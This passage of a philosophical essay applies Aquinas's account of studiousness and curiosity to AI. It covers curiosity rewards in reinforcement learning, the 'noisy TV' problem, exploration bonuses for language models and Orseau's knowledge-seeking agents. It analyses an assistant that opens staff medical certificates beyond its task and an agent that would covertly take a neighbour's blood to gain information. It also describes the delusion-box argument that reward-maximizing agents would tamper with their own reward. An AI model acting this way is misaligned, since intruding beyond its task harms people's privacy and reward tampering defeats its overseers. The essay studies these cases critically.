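The literal reply is that the program pried, as a nosy colleague would have done. Xu cites John Sullins, whose view could support this. Sullins holds that a robot is a full moral agent if it acts without others' direct control, seems to act deliberately, and behaves in a way that implies responsibility towards others. If that is correct, the firm may blame the program itself, and the program's makers may argue that some of the blame has passed from them to it. But the evidence is a list of opened files, which cannot show that the program grasped an end as an end. Sullins's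 condition that the robot should *seem* deliberate has the same weakness, because Aquinas's hound seems deliberate too. The literal reply requires a theory of mind on which a program can have a will, and although such theories exist, Aquinas would have rejected them.

The analogical reply substitutes the objective function, the score that training is meant to raise, for appetite. In the hallway example, this is the total reward *G*. An objective function directs a system towards some outcomes and away from others, as an appetite does. One can therefore ask, as Aquinas did about the desire to know, whether it gives inquiry too much weight and whether it ties inquiry to a purpose. Neither Tabaczek nor Xu applies the four disorders to an objective function, though Tabaczek's "machine" virtues would allow it.

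In question 21 of the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas uses *peccatum*, the ordinary Latin word for sin, for any action that lacks due order to its end, in nature and the arts as well as in morals. He assigns blame only to voluntary actions. So a thing can act in a disordered way without being to blame, as a clock does when it runs fast.

The analogy is imperfect in ways that matter in practice. A temperate person has a desire and a reason that governs it, and the two can conflict. The hallway robot has a single total reward, in which only the weight β limits the curiosity reward. It is also unclear where the machine's "appetite" is. The objective function shapes the policy during training, but the policy then acts without it, so a system may keep opening files after the rewards for doing so have stopped. An engineer who examines only the objective could therefore miss a disorder that is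 obvious in the behaviour.

On the analogical reply, the firm needs to test the program before concluding anything. It could move the medical certificates to another folder and ask for the same meeting room again, or give the program an unrelated task, and see whether the program still looks for the certificates. If it does, the firm may say that the program has a standing tendency to search beyond its task, but not that it deserves blame. The firm may expect the same behaviour elsewhere, and it has a reason to retrain the program or restrict its access. If the program opened the certificates only because someone had filed them under "Rooms", it had no such tendency, and the mistake was in the filing.

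The remaining reply is that the fault lies with the people who set the objective, as one blames the archer for the arrow. This reply is the closest to Aquinas, and Xu's idea of delegated virtues also suggests it, since designers who can delegate a good purpose can delegate a bad one. But a careful designer can train a system that picks up a habit she had no reason to expect, just as wind can make an archer's arrow miss. To hold her responsible, the firm would need evidence of what she knew, tested and ignored.

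Moving the fault to the designer also changes what the fault is. An engineer who rewards an agent too much for surprise need not have a disordered desire for knowledge herself, so the word "curiosity" describes the agent rather than her fault. She may instead be hasty or careless, which Aquinas would call a failure of prudence.

The test can apply in its full sense to the people who use AI. Loria (2025), in *Contemplación vs. producción*, applies studiousness and curiosity to people who live with AI, not to the machines. He thinks AI may be both a marvellous tool for producing things and a threat to the leisure that serious study needs. A manager who tells the assistant to find out which of his staff have been ill, because he enjoys knowing, has the vice of curiosity that Aquinas described, and the assistant is only his instrument.

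The analogical reply and the archer reply are compatible, but they need different evidence. Records of what a system searched for, and tests that change its task, can show whether its inquiry is disordered. Who should answer for the disorder depends on what the people around the system intended and could have foreseen, and neither question depends on whether the machine has a will.

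## Agents rewarded for surprise, from video games to language models

Researchers who train game-playing agents have run tests of this kind for years, though for other reasons. They choose the reward, record where the agent goes, and change its surroundings to see how its behaviour changes. Many of these agents receive the simplest kind of curiosity reward, which they get when they fail to predict what they will see next.

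### How an agent earns points for a wrong prediction

The agent has a *world model*, usually a neural network, that forecasts the next observation from the current one and from the action the agent is about to take. The agent acts, receives the real observation *oₜ₊₁*, and collects a reward equal to the squared distance between it and the forecast *ôₜ₊₁*:

r_curiosity = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

The world model then learns from its error, so the same step will produce a smaller error next time, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to large errors. The agent therefore keeps moving to places it cannot yet predict, and the reward for visiting each place shrinks as the place becomes familiar.

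Suppose the agent sees a room as an image of four pixels, each black (0) or white (1). On the first visit, the world model predicts 0.5 for every pixel, and the error is 4 × 0.5² = 1. After several visits, its predictions are off by only 0.1 each, and the error has fallen to 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Now suppose a screen in the room sets every pixel at random. The best possible prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, so the agent still earns 1 point on its thousandth visit.

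The idea goes back to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991), which describes an agent that received more reward the worse it predicted. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, published the same year, addresses the trouble with random screens through a system that seeks situations in which it expects to learn something. Its reward depends on how much its predictions improve, so a random screen, whose error is 1 before training and 1 after it, should give no reward. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial environment with some randomness and reported that it could outperform earlier systems that gathered experience by methods such as random search.

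Improvement is harder to measure than error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody yet had a computationally feasible way to measure improvement. They went back to rewarding error and tried to keep the noise out of the observations.

### What surprise achieved in video games

Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so it would keep earning points from them forever, although the leaves don't affect it. The researchers wanted the agent to attend only to things it can control or that can affect it, such as another driver's vehicle.

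Their method trains a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent took between them. The network has to represent the walls, which shift when the agent turns, but it can discard the leaves. The world model then predicts this reduced description instead of the raw pixels.

They tested the method in VizDoom, a research environment based on the shooting game Doom, on a map of nine rooms where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learning method with no curiosity reward never found it, while the agent with the curiosity reward learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the curiosity reward scored perfectly in 66% of runs, a rough figure because each method had only three runs. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, this agent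 still scored perfectly from the nearer starting room, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

A drawback of the filter is that it keeps only what helps to identify the agent's own actions, so an agent built this way would have no reason to look at the stars.

The same team trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. The agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, perhaps because an agent that dies early sees only the part of the level it already knows.

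Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, extended this to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and again withheld the games' own rewards. They also removed the signal that tells an agent its game has ended, because it can reveal what the game rewards. An agent using the features from Pathak's method outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another agent, trained on many more copies of the game at once, discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong against each other had rallies so long that they broke the emulator.

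Burda and colleagues suggest that these agents, which had no purpose beyond surprise, succeeded because of how games are designed. Designers arrange levels so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things, so novelty and points tend to coincide. In the games where they didn't coincide, or where the agent explored inefficiently, it sometimes did worse than random play. The agents' success may not mean that inquiry needs no further purpose, since the designers had in effect supplied one when they laid out the game. An agent exploring a company's file system could not count on anyone having done the same.

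### The television

Burda and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect world model can't predict a random event, so the expected reward for watching one is its entropy. An agent that maximizes surprise will therefore seek the highest entropy it can find. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an example that Pathak and colleagues take from Schmidhuber (2010). In the example, an agent watches a television showing white noise, and every image is new and unpredictable.

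Burda and colleagues tested the television in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned one point for reaching the far room. Before they added the television, an agent with only that reward never found the goal in any trial, while one that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then added the television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with a long enough run the agents did sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently. The usual claim that the agent never stops watching the television is therefore too strong for this experiment.

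The filter failed because the agent now partly controlled the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote. The second may be the worse trap. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested a surprise-seeking agent, BYOL-Explore, in a maze where random pixels appeared whenever it chose to do nothing, and it chose to do nothing endlessly.

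The same problem can arise without a television. In a second study, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained a surprise-seeking agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. The agent settled into walking back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could never predict whether the next step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

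### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' remedy, random network distillation, gives the agent a different thing to predict. They take a neural network, set its weights at random and never train it. This *target* network turns any image into a list of numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to produce the same list from the same image, and the agent's reward is the predictor's error:

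r_curiosity = ‖predictor(oₜ₊₁) − target(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The predictor copies these arbitrary numbers well for images like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how new an image is.

The target network always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in the environment no longer makes the prediction problem unsolvable. For example, if a coin shows one of two pictures, the target network might turn heads into (0.3, −1.2) and tails into (0.8, 0.1). The agent still can't predict the toss, but its reward doesn't depend on that. Once the predictor has learned both pairs of numbers, the reward is almost zero whichever way the coin lands. Likewise, the boundary between the two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the target network's outputs for both rooms.

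On that game the new agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run an agent visited all 24 and completed the level. But in Pitfall!, another Atari game, neither the new agent nor the plain one found any positive reward.

Burda and colleagues also noticed an odd behavior they call "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

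The coin has only two faces, but a screen of white noise can show far more images than any agent can see. A screen of 200 black-or-white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10⁶⁰, so the agent will almost certainly never see the same one twice. If the predictor can't generalize from one such image to the next, random network distillation will treat each one as new and reward the agent for seeing it.

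Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this case in *Curiosity-Critic*. Their agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed 200-pixel image, while each cell in the right half shows a new random image at every visit. They trained the same world model with several rewards, running each five times for 35,000 steps, and then measured the model's prediction error on the left half, the only learnable half.

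| What the agent earned points for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the image | 6.84 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the estimated noise | 1.86 |

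A world model that guessed 0.5 for all 200 pixels would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for raw error therefore ended with a world model that predicted the learnable half no better than that constant guess. Random network distillation did nearly as badly when it received the image but beat random movement when it received only the cell's position. A designer had to choose the position over the image as its input, and designers won't always know which input is useful.

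In other tests, too, random network distillation was only a partial cure. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a 3D maze carried a television that it could watch at any time, and random network distillation gave its highest rewards for the noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares random network distillation with a method that steers towards a single given goal. The agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. However, the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other method.

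The last row of the table is Bhaskara and Wang's own method. They train another network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain on each step however long the world model trains. The agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate. In the four-pixel example, a random screen has an error of 1 and an estimate of 1, so the reward is 0. An unfamiliar room has an error of 1 and an estimate near 0, so the reward is nearly 1. If the critic's estimate for a random screen is too low, the agent keeps going back, which provides more data for correcting the estimate.

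The inventors tested their method only on this small grid, which they chose to show the problem clearly, and they say its behaviour with richer images is unknown. The critic also classes as noise whatever this world model cannot learn, even if a larger one could. Aquinas's fourth disorder likewise depends on the learner's own capacity. But if the critic wrongly classed a difficult subject as impossible to learn, the agent would stop pursuing something it could have learned with more practice.

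### The coin and the door

The difference between surprise and information gain can be calculated in a smaller world, where an agent may look at one of two things at each step. One is a coin that the agent knows is fair and that somebody tosses before every look. The other is a door that has a 0.9 probability of being locked and stays locked or unlocked throughout.

Under a reward for surprise, each look at the coin pays 1 bit, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1 whichever way it lands. The first look at the door pays 0.152 bits if it is locked (−log₂ 0.9) and 3.322 bits if it is open (−log₂ 0.1). The average is

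0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

After one look at the door, the agent knows the answer, and looking again gives no reward. Looking at the door at any step means giving up 1 bit from the coin for at most 0.469 bits, so the agent never does it. A more patient agent wouldn't look either, because the coin will still give 1 bit at every later step.

Under a reward for information gain, the agent gets 0 bits from the coin but still averages 0.469 bits from the door. Finding the door locked raises the probability that it is locked from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.152 bits. Finding it open raises the probability that it is open from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 3.322 bits. The agent looks at the door once. Surprise and information gain are equal for the door because its state doesn't change and one look settles it. If somebody reset the lock at random before each look, with the same known odds, the door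 would be like the coin, and each look would bring an average surprise of 0.469 bits but no information gain.

The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) shows the same contrast on a grid, where a tile beside the starting point emits random signals. Agents that seek entropy stay and watch the tile, while an agent that seeks information gain ignores it and explores.

A designer can draw the surprise-seeking agent away from the coin by giving it a task, but only if the agent already knows about the reward for it. Suppose there is a prize worth *V* points behind the door, which the agent collects at once if it finds the door open. With the weight β on the curiosity reward, a look at the door is now worth 0.1*V* + 0.469β on average and a look at the coin is worth β, so the agent chooses the door if *V* is greater than 5.31β. With β = 0.1, any prize worth more than about half a point is enough.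 Until the agent finds the prize, though, *V* has no effect on its choice and it looks at the coin.

The literature does not seem to include a comparison of these agents with Aquinas's disorders. The judge who studied geometry while his cases waited shows wrong priority, because he neglected a duty. The agent watching the coin resembles him if someone built it to find out whether the door is locked, since the coin takes up time that belongs to that task. If nobody did, the agent has no duty to neglect, and the charge of wrong priority does not apply. The maze with the television is a closer match to the judge's case, since its designers did reward the agent for reaching the far room.

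A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the judge ends the day knowing more geometry, which is a worthy study, while an agent that has watched a million tosses of a coin it knew to be fair has learned nothing about the coin. All four of Aquinas's disorders involve a person who is seeking some truth, even if at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A surprise-seeking agent can spend its whole existence on what looks like inquiry without gaining any knowledge, so in the pure case it is more accurate to say it has stopped inquiring.

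Augustine's example of a dog chasing a hare is a closer comparison, since he learned little from watching the chase, much as the agent learns little from watching the screen. A television that is already on resembles the chase he happened to pass in the country. An agent that holds the remote, or chooses to do nothing because that fills the screen with noise, is more like Augustine before he gave up going to the circus to watch such chases, because it seeks out the spectacle and helps produce it.

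The agent's case differs from Augustine's because Augustine had a serious thought to return to and could recognize the hare as an interruption. The television doesn't interrupt an agent whose only reward is surprise, since watching it is the agent's best available policy. The agent is succeeding at what its designers rewarded, even though they wanted something else.

### The opposite fault

An agent can also search too little, which we can call "negligence". The agents without a curiosity reward in the two mazes are simple cases, since they never reached the goal. Negligence is different from stopping at the right time. Aquinas's hound took the third road without sniffing it because it had nothing more to learn by doing so, whereas these agents still had much to learn.

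Curiosity rewards can produce negligence too. When Pathak and colleagues took an agent that had learned on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and ran it unchanged on the third, it covered an average distance of about 319 in the game's units. After further training there with only the curiosity reward, it covered about 98. The agent found one point in the level very hard to pass and had already learned to predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero. With nothing to reinforce the policy, the agent's skills decayed. The researchers compare this to boredom. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a similar weakness in random network distillation, whose reward fades as the predictor improves.

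The same fault now troubles the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem whose answer is known, and a program checks only whether the final answer is right. One common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

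Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

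Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *CDE* that exploration collapses because this training strongly favours whatever already works. The entropy of the model's choices drops sharply as it grows more certain of its next word, and it settles on one way of answering before it has tried enough others. If it then keeps giving the same wrong answer to a problem, it cannot improve on that problem, because the formula can reward only differences between answers in the group.

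Some older ways of rewarding exploration don't work well for language models. Dai and colleagues tried rewarding a model for unusual lines of reasoning by sorting its answers into categories and counting how often each came up, but most of the answers fell into the same few categories. An entropy bonus depends on how likely the model was to choose each possible word, so it is the same whether or not the model then makes a confident mistake.

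CDE stands for "Curiosity-Driven Exploration". Its first bonus is the model's average surprise at its own answer, which the paper calls perplexity:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | the question and the words so far)

*T* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. With natural logarithms, *B* is 0.105 if the model gave each token a probability of 0.9, and 0.693 if it gave each a probability of 0.5.

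A model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, which would be a noisy television of its own making. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the reward for the answer:

total = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the limit, and ω is a weight that they reduce during training. If α = 0.5, κ = 4 and ω = 1, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then a right answer scores 1.25 when the model was unsure of it and 1.05 when the model was confident. A wrong answer scores −0.75 and −0.95 in the same two cases, and the limit keeps its score negative however novel it is.

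Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of competition and textbook mathematics problems. It averaged 48.2% when trained with GRPO alone and 50.6% with the bonus added. Its score rose from 63.6% to 67.8% on AMC23, a set of American competition problems, and from about 21% to a little over 23% on each of the two harder AIME sets. Its score on MATH, already 87.3%, barely changed. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the set, and the results table doesn't show how much scores varied across repeated training runs. The chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as one would expect if the model was trying a wider range of approaches.

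A second bonus uses the value function, which estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. Dai and colleagues trained several of these estimators on different samples of the data and rewarded the model for exploring answers on which they disagreed. With 16 estimators, the average score was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for PPO, a different standard method. The disagreement shrank as training went on, which fits the idea that it measures unfamiliarity. Dai and colleagues also mention two related efforts from 2025, one that adds a counting bonus when training models on human preferences and one that adapts random network distillation to reasoning.

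Dai and colleagues found that early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This gap shrank as training continued and eventually disappeared, so the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. They call this "calibration collapse". When they added the perplexity bonus, the gap remained.

The second side of studiousness in Aquinas, the keenness that overcomes reluctance to learn, explains part of this. A model that repeats its usual method when another would solve the problem resembles a student who won't learn a second technique because the first usually works. Calibration collapse makes this worse because a person who feels equally sure of everything has no reason to check anything. The agent stuck in Super Mario Bros. fits Aquinas's description even better, because it stopped exploring where further discovery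 took hard work.

Aquinas, however, traces the reluctance to the body, which finds learning tiresome, and neither the model nor the game agent gets tired. The model instead narrows its answers because training reinforces what has succeeded. It also looks nothing up during this training, so the bonus makes it try more kinds of reasoning but not consult outside sources.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that never decreases. The model's average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and its entropy kept fluctuating. Reducing the bonus gradually helped somewhat, but the best schedule kept it strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. Aquinas assigned both keenness and restraint to one virtue, in a person who judges when each is needed. In this experiment, the researchers made that judgement by fixing the schedule before training began.

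## An agent whose only goal is knowledge

An agent with no task doesn't need a schedule like that, because exploration has nothing to compete with. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes such an agent. It has no teacher and gets no reward from outside, and its goal is to explore its world completely and in the best possible way.

Most learning agents must choose between using what they know to collect rewards and exploring in the hope of finding better ones. Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this dilemma, because it achieves its goal by exploring. His agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run exactly, so its behaviour follows from its objective alone, without the accidental effects of training. This makes it a cleaner test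 case than the game-playing agents.

### A prior over every computable world

The agent borrows most of its machinery from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that maximizes reward. AIXI starts with a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could generate, including those with chance events, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. In the usual version, the weight of an environment ν is

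w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The agent then updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, in implementation, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-maximizing Bayesian agent only in their utility functions. Both kinds of agent hold the same beliefs and plan in the same way, but knowledge-seeking agents rank possible futures by what they would learn.

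### Entropy or information

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two such utility functions. Let *e* be a whole sequence of observations, from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, that might follow if the agent adopts the policy π. Each environment ν gives that sequence a probability ν(e). The agent's own prediction is the average of these, using its current weights (rescaled to add up to 1):

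ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

The *entropy-seeking* agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

V_H(π) = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

which is the entropy of everything it might observe. The *information-seeking* agent uses

V_I(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

which is its expected information gain. The ratio ν(e)/ξ(e) is large when ν predicted the observations much better than the agent's overall average did, and in that case they are strong evidence for ν.

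A little algebra connects the two:

V_H(π) = V_I(π) + Σ w(ν) H_ν(π)

Here H_ν(π) is the entropy that the observations would still have if the agent knew it was in environment ν. This last term measures noise. It is zero in a deterministic environment, so the two agents have the same goal if every hypothesis is deterministic. Otherwise the entropy-seeking agent values noise as highly as knowledge, and Leike and Hutter write that noise distracts it from telling environments apart. Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent had this defect and might stare at a detuned television forever.

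Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected it by switching to V_I. Their agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of the difference between probability distributions that defines information gain.

Entropy can mislead an agent even without a noisy screen. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action shows the agent which world it is in one time in ten, and otherwise the world ends. The second ends the world half the time, and otherwise shows the same thing in both worlds. If the designer forgets to rescale the probabilities to leave out the endings, the first action has a value of 0.432 and the second a value of 0.5, so the agent takes the second, even though it can learn nothing from it.

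### What the agent can learn

Orseau proved in 2011 that, given suitable rules for how far ahead it plans, the entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. This means that the value of its policy, measured by its own objective, converges to the best possible value. KL-KSA also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in environments with chance events.

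Agents that maximize reward generally don't learn much. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why with what Orseau calls the "good enough effect". Suppose one action earns an agent half a point at every step, while trying the alternative takes several steps that earn nothing. After enough fruitless trials, the agent calculates that another isn't worthwhile and never tries again. If the alternative later starts to yield a full point per step, the agent misses out on half a point at every step and never finds out. A knowledge-seeking agent receives no reward that could be good enough, so it keeps exploring as long as it expects to learn something. Theorists have therefore used its method of exploration in reward-maximizing agents such as BayesExp and Inq.

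These theorems are about the long run. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and they put no limit on how long the agent may take to learn it. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary computer could approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker only with a procedure that keeps revising its answer. The answer would eventually come close to the right one, but an observer could not tell when it had.

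Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels later extended KL-KSA to quantum environments in *QKSA*. Kim and Lee (*A Model-Free Universal AI*, 2026) returned to agents that maximize reward. They proved that, under certain conditions, one such agent, AIQI, can come as close as its designer likes to the best possible behaviour in the long run. AIQI predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of its environment, and explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. It would be hard to turn into a knowledge-seeker, because information gain measures changes in beliefs about the environment, and AIQI has no such beliefs.

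### A limited amount to want

This agent's desire for knowledge is only partly unbounded, because there is a limit to how much it can expect to learn. If it starts with eight equally likely hypotheses, it needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to find the true one. It can't expect to gain more than that however long it explores, because once it is certain which hypothesis is true, it has nothing left to learn.

The same argument works for unequal weights. The observations can raise the weight of the true environment from w(ν) to 1 at most, which is a gain of log₂ [1/w(ν)] bits. Averaging over the environments that might be the true one gives

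total expected information ≤ Σ w(ν) log₂ [1/w(ν)] = H(w)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. The expected gains from each step add up to the expected gain over the whole period, so the limit applies to everything the agent will ever learn.

This requires a prior with finite entropy. Any prior over finitely many environments has finite entropy, but a prior over infinitely many can have infinite entropy. The usual 2^(−K) prior does, because its weights shrink too slowly as environments become more complex. A designer can make the entropy finite by squaring the weights and rescaling them, which makes complex environments even less likely. Even under the usual prior, the log-probability of the true environment ν can rise by at most K(ν) bits. The entropy is infinite because it averages over environments of ever greater complexity.

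For the entropy-seeking agent there is no such ceiling, since a source of noise never runs out.

An information-seeking agent whose prior has finite entropy seeks only a limited amount of information, but its objective doesn't restrict how it may get that information.

### Asking the neighbour or taking his blood

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a man next door has diabetes and starts with a probability of 1/2 that he does. It has one step left and three possible actions. It can ask the man's brother, who answers correctly 90% of the time whether or not the man has diabetes. It can take a sample of the man's blood while he sleeps, for a test that is never wrong. Or it can toss a coin it knows is fair.

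If the brother says yes, the probability of diabetes rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits

A "no" brings the same gain but moves the probability in the other direction. The blood test moves the probability to 0 or 1, so it gives 1 bit.

| Action | Value to the entropy-seeking agent | Value to the information-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
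| Ask the brother | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Take the blood | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The information-seeking agent takes the blood. It would do so even if the needle hurt the man, infected him or killed him, because V_I includes none of these outcomes. The entropy-seeking agent has no preference among the three actions, since it treats the brother's mistakes and the result of the coin toss as if they were facts about the neighbour. Correcting the defect that made the older, entropy-seeking agent watch television also gives the newer, information-seeking agent a definite reason to intrude.

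Asking more people doesn't remove the agent's reason to do the blood test. Two brothers, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, would together give 0.742 bits. Any finite number of such witnesses leaves some doubt, which the blood test removes. A human investigator would usually decide that the remaining doubt isn't worth a needle. This agent values only knowledge, so it would use the needle to gain even a thousandth of a bit if it had no better use for its time.

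With a longer lifetime, the agent does have one reason to be careful. If it expects to learn a good deal from the neighbour later, it will prefer a method that keeps him alive, because he can't answer questions once he is dead. That reason weakens as the agent learns more about him, and it never covers harms that leave him just as informative, such as pain or humiliation. Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI depends on how far the same reason would protect humanity as a whole. Once the agent has learned everything it can, every action is worth 0 bits, so it has no reason to hurt anyone and no reason to avoid hurting them.

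A designer could subtract points for harm. If the penalty for taking the blood were more than the equivalent of 0.469 bits, the difference between the two methods, the agent would ask the brother. But it would then have a second goal, and its good behaviour would depend on how well the designer had measured harm.

### Whether the agent lacks a due end

The lack of a due end seems to fit this agent best of Aquinas's four disorders. Unlike the agent that watches a coin, it gains real knowledge, but its objective does not direct that knowledge to anything further. Aquinas denied that the highest human good is knowledge of just any truth, yet V_I measures knowledge of just any truth. If the agent starts with even odds on whether a new fever spreads from person to person, and on whether one pebble on a beach is heavier than the pebble beside it, each answer is worth 1 bit. The answer about the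 fever might lead to other discoveries, and the agent would plan for those, but it would value them in bits too.

The agent's defenders could reply that it has a higher aim than collecting facts, since it is trying to identify the one true environment, of which every fact is a part. This is a fair answer to the secular version of the disorder, in which each discovery serves only the next and no amount is ever enough. With a finite-entropy prior, the agent has a definite amount to learn and could in principle learn nearly all of it. Reichberg's comparison to a miser fits the entropy-seeking agent better, at least where noise keeps supplying it with unpredictable observations. But the reply doesn't answer Aquinas's own version. For him, the whole created world is still a creature, so a person could know all of it without directing that knowledge to God.

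If the principal's purpose replaces the knowledge of God as the proper end of inquiry, whether the agent passes Aquinas's test depends on where it runs. Orseau's agent is completely autonomous, so by design it serves no principal. But a laboratory could run an approximation of it in a simulated maze and use the map it produced. The inquiry would then serve the laboratory's purpose, as an arrow's flight serves the archer's, and the agent could hurt nobody in the maze. The same program running in a hospital would have the same objective, but it could hurt patients.

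The blood sample is harder to place on Aquinas's list. The fault lies in the method rather than the source, since the man's blood is not a forbidden teacher, as a demon is. The closest match is Aquinas's point about inquiring into other people's affairs, where he asks whether the inquirer keeps to charity and to the duties of his position. The agent's objective includes no such duties. The missing end does, however, help to explain the intrusion. Aquinas compares the will to the leader of an army. Truth is the good that one captain pursues, and the leader can order that captain to hold back for the sake of the whole. Orseau's agent pursues only that captain's good, and its objective contains no higher good that could rule out a way of getting the next bit.

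### Self-deception and survival

The agent has one advantage over most others in that it gains nothing by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", a device that uses a program supplied by the agent to change the agent's observations before they reach it. A robot that could rewire its own points counter would have a simple delusion box.

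Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximizes reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use it no later than when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

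If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a fixed goal would use the box to make it look as if the goal had been reached, and one rewarded for correct predictions would use it to give itself observations that are easy to predict.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by choosing what the box shows it. If the agent tells the box to show it a red square, it already knows what it will see, so the red square has a probability of 1 and carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. To learn anything, the agent has to let observations of the outside world pass through the box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal that protects an agent from deluding itself this way, though he said he wasn't completely sure.

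The argument has gaps. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, and they claim only that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not use the box *consistently*. They also had the entropy-seeking kind in mind, and Orseau later conceded that its staring at a detuned television could be called self-delusion, a gap that KL-KSA closes.

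A more practical problem is that the protection applies only to an agent whose utility *is* information gain. If an engineer calculates information gain and gives it to an ordinary learning program as a reward, that program is again a reward-maximizer. Tampering with the calculation might then be easier for the program than learning anything.

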